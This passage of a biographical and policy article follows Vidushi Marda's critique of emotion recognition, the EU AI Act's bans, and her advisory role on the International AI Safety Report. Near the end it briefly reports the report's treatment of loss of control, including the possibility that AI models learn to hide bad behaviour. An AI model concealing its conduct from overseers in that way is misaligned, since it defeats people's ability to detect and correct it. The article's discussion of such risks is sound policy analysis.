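Marda's second argument is meant to hold even if the software works. Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* reports that she told Politico emotion recognition has no ethical uses because it is inconsistent with dignity, privacy, freedom of opinion and the right against self-incrimination. Perfectly accurate software would make some of these problems worse. People who knew that a camera could detect disapproval would have to control their faces as well as their words, and staying silent would not protect a suspect if the police could read the answer anyway.

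Some of the best evidence for this is the marketing of one vendor, EmoKit. The company complained that China's criminal law now required better evidence, and it offered its product as help for police under pressure to solve cases. Marda and Ahmed reasonably took this to mean that police could use the software to get around suspects' new protections.

The law on self-incrimination is less settled than they suggest. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) that the right doesn't cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as breath and blood samples. A vendor could argue that this includes a raised pulse. The best answer is that police want to use the pulse as a confession, and the right exists to stop them from forcing people to confess.

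Better accuracy affects one part of the rights case. A tool that doesn't work fails the necessity part of the three-part test. If it worked, governments would have a stronger claim, and critics would have to rely on proportionality and on the rights that even an accurate tool would violate.

ARTICLE 19 called for a ban on the design, development, sale, use and export of emotion recognition technology for all purposes. The argument is strong for police interrogation and compulsory schooling, where people can't refuse. It is much weaker for a driver who chooses a car that picks music to suit their mood, or for an autistic person who wants help reading other people's expressions. The study mentions a device that helps autistic people do this but excludes medical uses from detailed analysis, so it doesn't justify banning them. Marda's reason for acting early was that once a city has cameras everywhere,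 "it doesn't cost that much to add a new emotion recognition service".

### What the law prohibits in 2026

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some of these practices since February 2025, banning AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the Act's explanatory text, the drafters give reasons similar to Marda and Ahmed's, including the technology's weak scientific basis, cultural differences and the imbalance of power between the people involved.

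The Hangzhou system in its original form would probably be illegal in the EU. Police interrogation tools would be legal, because the AI Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk" and allows it under conditions that don't apply yet. Most of the driving products would also be legal, because a private car isn't a workplace, the safety exception could cover a taxi driver, and the Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion.

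The Act bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, predictions about places are in principle outside the ban. Hotspot maps like Delhi's would so be lawful under this rule, even though the harm Marda and Narayan describe affects people because of where they live. The ban might cover the suspect analysis in CMAPS, depending on what that analysis relies on.

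ARTICLE 19 was among several groups that pressed the EU for a complete ban on emotion recognition, and Marda was arguing for one before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal didn't include the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, which was added later in negotiations involving many other participants. The timing doesn't show that her research influenced either rule.

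None of this binds the institutions she studied. India's data protection act of 2023 exempts the prevention and investigation of crime from most of its duties. China's personal information law, adopted in 2021 after the study came out, still allows cameras that identify people in public places where public security requires them.

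## The AI Collaborative and the International AI Safety Report

While at ARTICLE 19, Marda joined the steering committee of REAL ML, the nonprofit whose workshop participants had commented on drafts of her emotion recognition study. She later became its co-executive director. Researchers in algorithmic accountability study the harms that automated systems cause and who is responsible for them, but their findings often appear in conference papers that regulators and campaigners never read. REAL ML tries to get those findings used. For example, an audit showing that a benefits system wrongly rejects disabled applicants might become a complaint to a regulator or a proposal for a new law.

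Neither of Marda's REAL ML posts has a public start date. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed her as a senior adviser from REAL ML. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed her in the same role but from the AI Collaborative. She probably moved between those dates, though she may have held posts at both organisations for a while.

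She also advises Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, and the Social Science Research Council lists her as a member of UN Global Pulse's expert group on the governance of data and AI. According to Data & Society, she took part in advocacy on the EU's AI Act and regularly contributes to UN resolutions on privacy, free expression and digital technology. Outside contributors can suggest wording and evidence for such resolutions, but governments decide what to adopt, and most of the resolutions don't bind them.

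### The AI Collaborative

The AI Collaborative started in 2023 and has an address in Redwood City, California, according to Civic Tech Guide's directory entry *AI Collaborative* (2025). It belongs to The Omidyar Group, the family of organisations set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025) places it inside the Omidyar Network, but this seems to be a mistake, because The Omidyar Group lists the Omidyar Network as a separate member and says that its organisations operate independently.

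Martin Tisné became the AI Collaborative's chief executive in November 2023, according to his biography on geopolitique.eu. He had been a vice president of Luminate, another Omidyar foundation, which supports work on technology and human rights. Before that, he helped found the Open Government Partnership, in which over 70 countries now take part. The Paris Peace Forum says the AI Collaborative aims to help regulate AI according to democratic values and ensure the public has a voice in that regulation. In 2018, Marda had similarly called for civil society to have an equal role in India's AI debate.

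The organisation's best-known project is Current AI, a foundation that makes grants for public interest work on AI. It was launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The French government, the AI Collaborative and a coalition of other countries, companies and philanthropies gave it an initial $400 million, and it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Google and Salesforce were "core partners".

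Tisné ran one of the funders, served as France's special envoy for public interest AI at the summit, and founded Current AI, whose board he chairs. Those connections probably made it easier to raise the money, but they also give a small group a lot of say over which projects count as being in the public interest. Some of the companies paying for the work could also be criticised in it. ARTICLE 19 took a similar risk when it joined the Partnership on AI. It is unclear what part, if any, Marda had in setting up Current AI.

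By October 2026, The Omidyar Group's list no longer included an "AI Collaborative" but did include "The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest", a philanthropic organisation that raises attention and funding to help build and govern AI in the public interest. This is probably the same organisation, renamed, since the purpose matches and no other member of the group fits.

Marda's title at the AI Collaborative is less certain than her affiliation with it. The Safety Report lists advisers' organisations but not their jobs, so it doesn't show whether she makes grants, runs a programme or advises on policy. The title of co-executive director comes from her work at REAL ML. The latest dated listing of her at the AI Collaborative seems to be from February 2026, with no clear sign that she has changed roles since.

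### How the Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, chairs it. The report covers general-purpose AI, or models that can perform many tasks, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. It summarizes existing research on what these models can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend policies.

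The interim version of May 2024 had 75 contributors, and the first full edition in January 2025 had 96. AI was changing too fast for one report a year, so the team added two shorter updates. The first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) appeared in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their risks. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report*) followed in November and covered safeguards. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Marda is a senior adviser on all five publications.

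| Publication | Marda's affiliation | Coverage closest to her earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | REAL ML | Bias, privacy and technical methods for fairness |
| First edition, January 2025 | AI Collaborative | Bias, privacy and technical methods for privacy |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | AI Collaborative | Limits of tests conducted only in English |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | AI Collaborative | Companies' own safety frameworks |
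| Second edition, February 2026 | AI Collaborative | Human autonomy; no separate section on bias or privacy |

A team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they knew about. The writers then combined the drafts and sent the result to three sets of reviewers: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations; the senior advisers, described as "leading international researchers"; and companies and civil society organisations. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it.

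Marda therefore doesn't represent India. In January 2025 India's nominee was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Marda is one of 24 senior advisers in the 2026 edition and one of the few lawyers in the group. Most of the advisers are computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Her legal and human rights background may be useful here because the companies that make the models also review the drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition. ARTICLE 19 isn't among the civil society reviewers of either full edition, though the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work on similar questions, reviewed both.

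Nobody outside the process can tell which passages Marda influenced, because the published report doesn't show which reviewer made which comment, and the writers could reject any comment. Her name in the report doesn't mean that she agrees with every finding. According to the 2026 disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The interim version had a section called "Differing views", but neither full edition has one, so an adviser who disagreed with the final text would have no obvious place in it to say so.

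### Bias, privacy and surveillance

The January 2025 edition had a section of about eight pages on bias and one of about ten pages on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and the other contributors treated bias as a malfunction that can lead to discrimination by race, gender, age, disability and other characteristics. A separate section covered privacy risks, including models that leak personal data from their training material and people who use AI to infer private facts about others. Marda had seen this second risk as a gap in Indian privacy law.

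The 2026 edition dropped both sections. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and noted that the previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. Neither edition has a separate section on surveillance.

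Bengio said the change was made because evidence about frontier risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review of it more useful, and because the Safety Report is supposed to complement the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations has set up. These are good reasons for dividing up the subject, since a report that tries to cover everything may do so poorly. But the division only works if governments read both assessments. An official who reads only the Safety Report could conclude that problems of discrimination and privacy are minor or already solved.

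The two kinds of risk are also hard to separate. A frontier model can infer more from a person's public posts than an older one could, so better capabilities make an old privacy problem worse. The new section on autonomy shows the same overlap. It discusses automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. Marda and Narayan had the same worry about Delhi's crime maps.

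Even the broader 2025 edition would not have covered most of what Marda studied in the field. The Delhi police's mapping system and the Chinese emotion recognition products each do one kind of task, so they fall outside a report on general-purpose AI. That boundary made more sense when police needed specialised software for these tasks. A force could now ask a general-purpose model to summarise emergency calls or judge a suspect's mood from a video, and the objections to the specialised products would still apply.

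The First Key Update contains a warning that matters for the countries where Marda has worked. Most tests of AI models use only English, so their results may overstate how well the models work in other languages. A ministry in India that relied on published scores could buy a system that performs much worse for people who speak Hindi or Tamil. (The update's figures for what models can do are already well out of date, but faster progress in English doesn't remove this problem.)

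### Technical fixes and voluntary rules

Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first full edition for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe works on system safety, an engineering tradition that treats accidents as failures of a whole system of people, organisations and machines. On this view, a reliable component isn't necessarily safe. For example, a model that transcribes every emergency call perfectly would still contribute to harm if the police ignored calls from poor districts. Marda had made a similar point about design choices and data.

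The criticism is partly fair. The 2025 edition's last main chapter was titled "Technical approaches to risk management", but it also recommended a system safety approach and mentioned organisational structures and human factors. In 2026 the chapter became "Risk management", with sections on institutional challenges and on society's ability to withstand harm. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of that edition, which may be a coincidence but suggests that the team was willing to hear from a critic.

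The Second Key Update is relevant to ARTICLE 19's complaint that nobody could enforce companies' ethics principles. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had published Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. Each framework describes the tests a company will run on its models and the precautions it will take as they become more capable. For instance, a company might promise stronger security if a test shows that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

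This is more specific than a promise to be fair or accountable, and an outsider can compare the company's conduct with what it wrote. But the company still chooses the tests, usually runs them itself and can rewrite the document. The 2026 edition notes that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. ARTICLE 19's objection is therefore weaker against these frameworks than against ethics principles, but it still applies wherever no regulator can check what a company has done.

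### Acting before the evidence is complete

Marda used to hear in meetings that there wasn't enough evidence to act on. The 2026 edition is organised around a version of that complaint, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

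Marda argued for acting early on emotion recognition, but that argument is harder to apply to loss of control. Vendors were already selling emotion recognition when she and Ahmed studied it, so they could examine its scientific basis and its customers. In January 2025, the Safety Report's contributors judged that existing AI systems couldn't undermine human control, and they disagreed about whether future ones would. They added that if progress were extremely rapid and models learned to hide bad behaviour, waiting for clear proof might leave too little time to prepare. The case for acting early on loss of control rests on how bad the outcome could be, whereas Marda could also point to a product that didn't do what its sellers claimed.

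Marda doesn't appear to have made a public statement on the safety of general-purpose AI since 2023. The nearest is the 2018 report she wrote for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, in which she treated talk of super-intelligent machines as a distraction from everyday harms. She may have changed her mind as the technology improved. She may equally hold the same view, and have become an adviser so that someone would raise those harms during the drafting of the International AI Safety Report.
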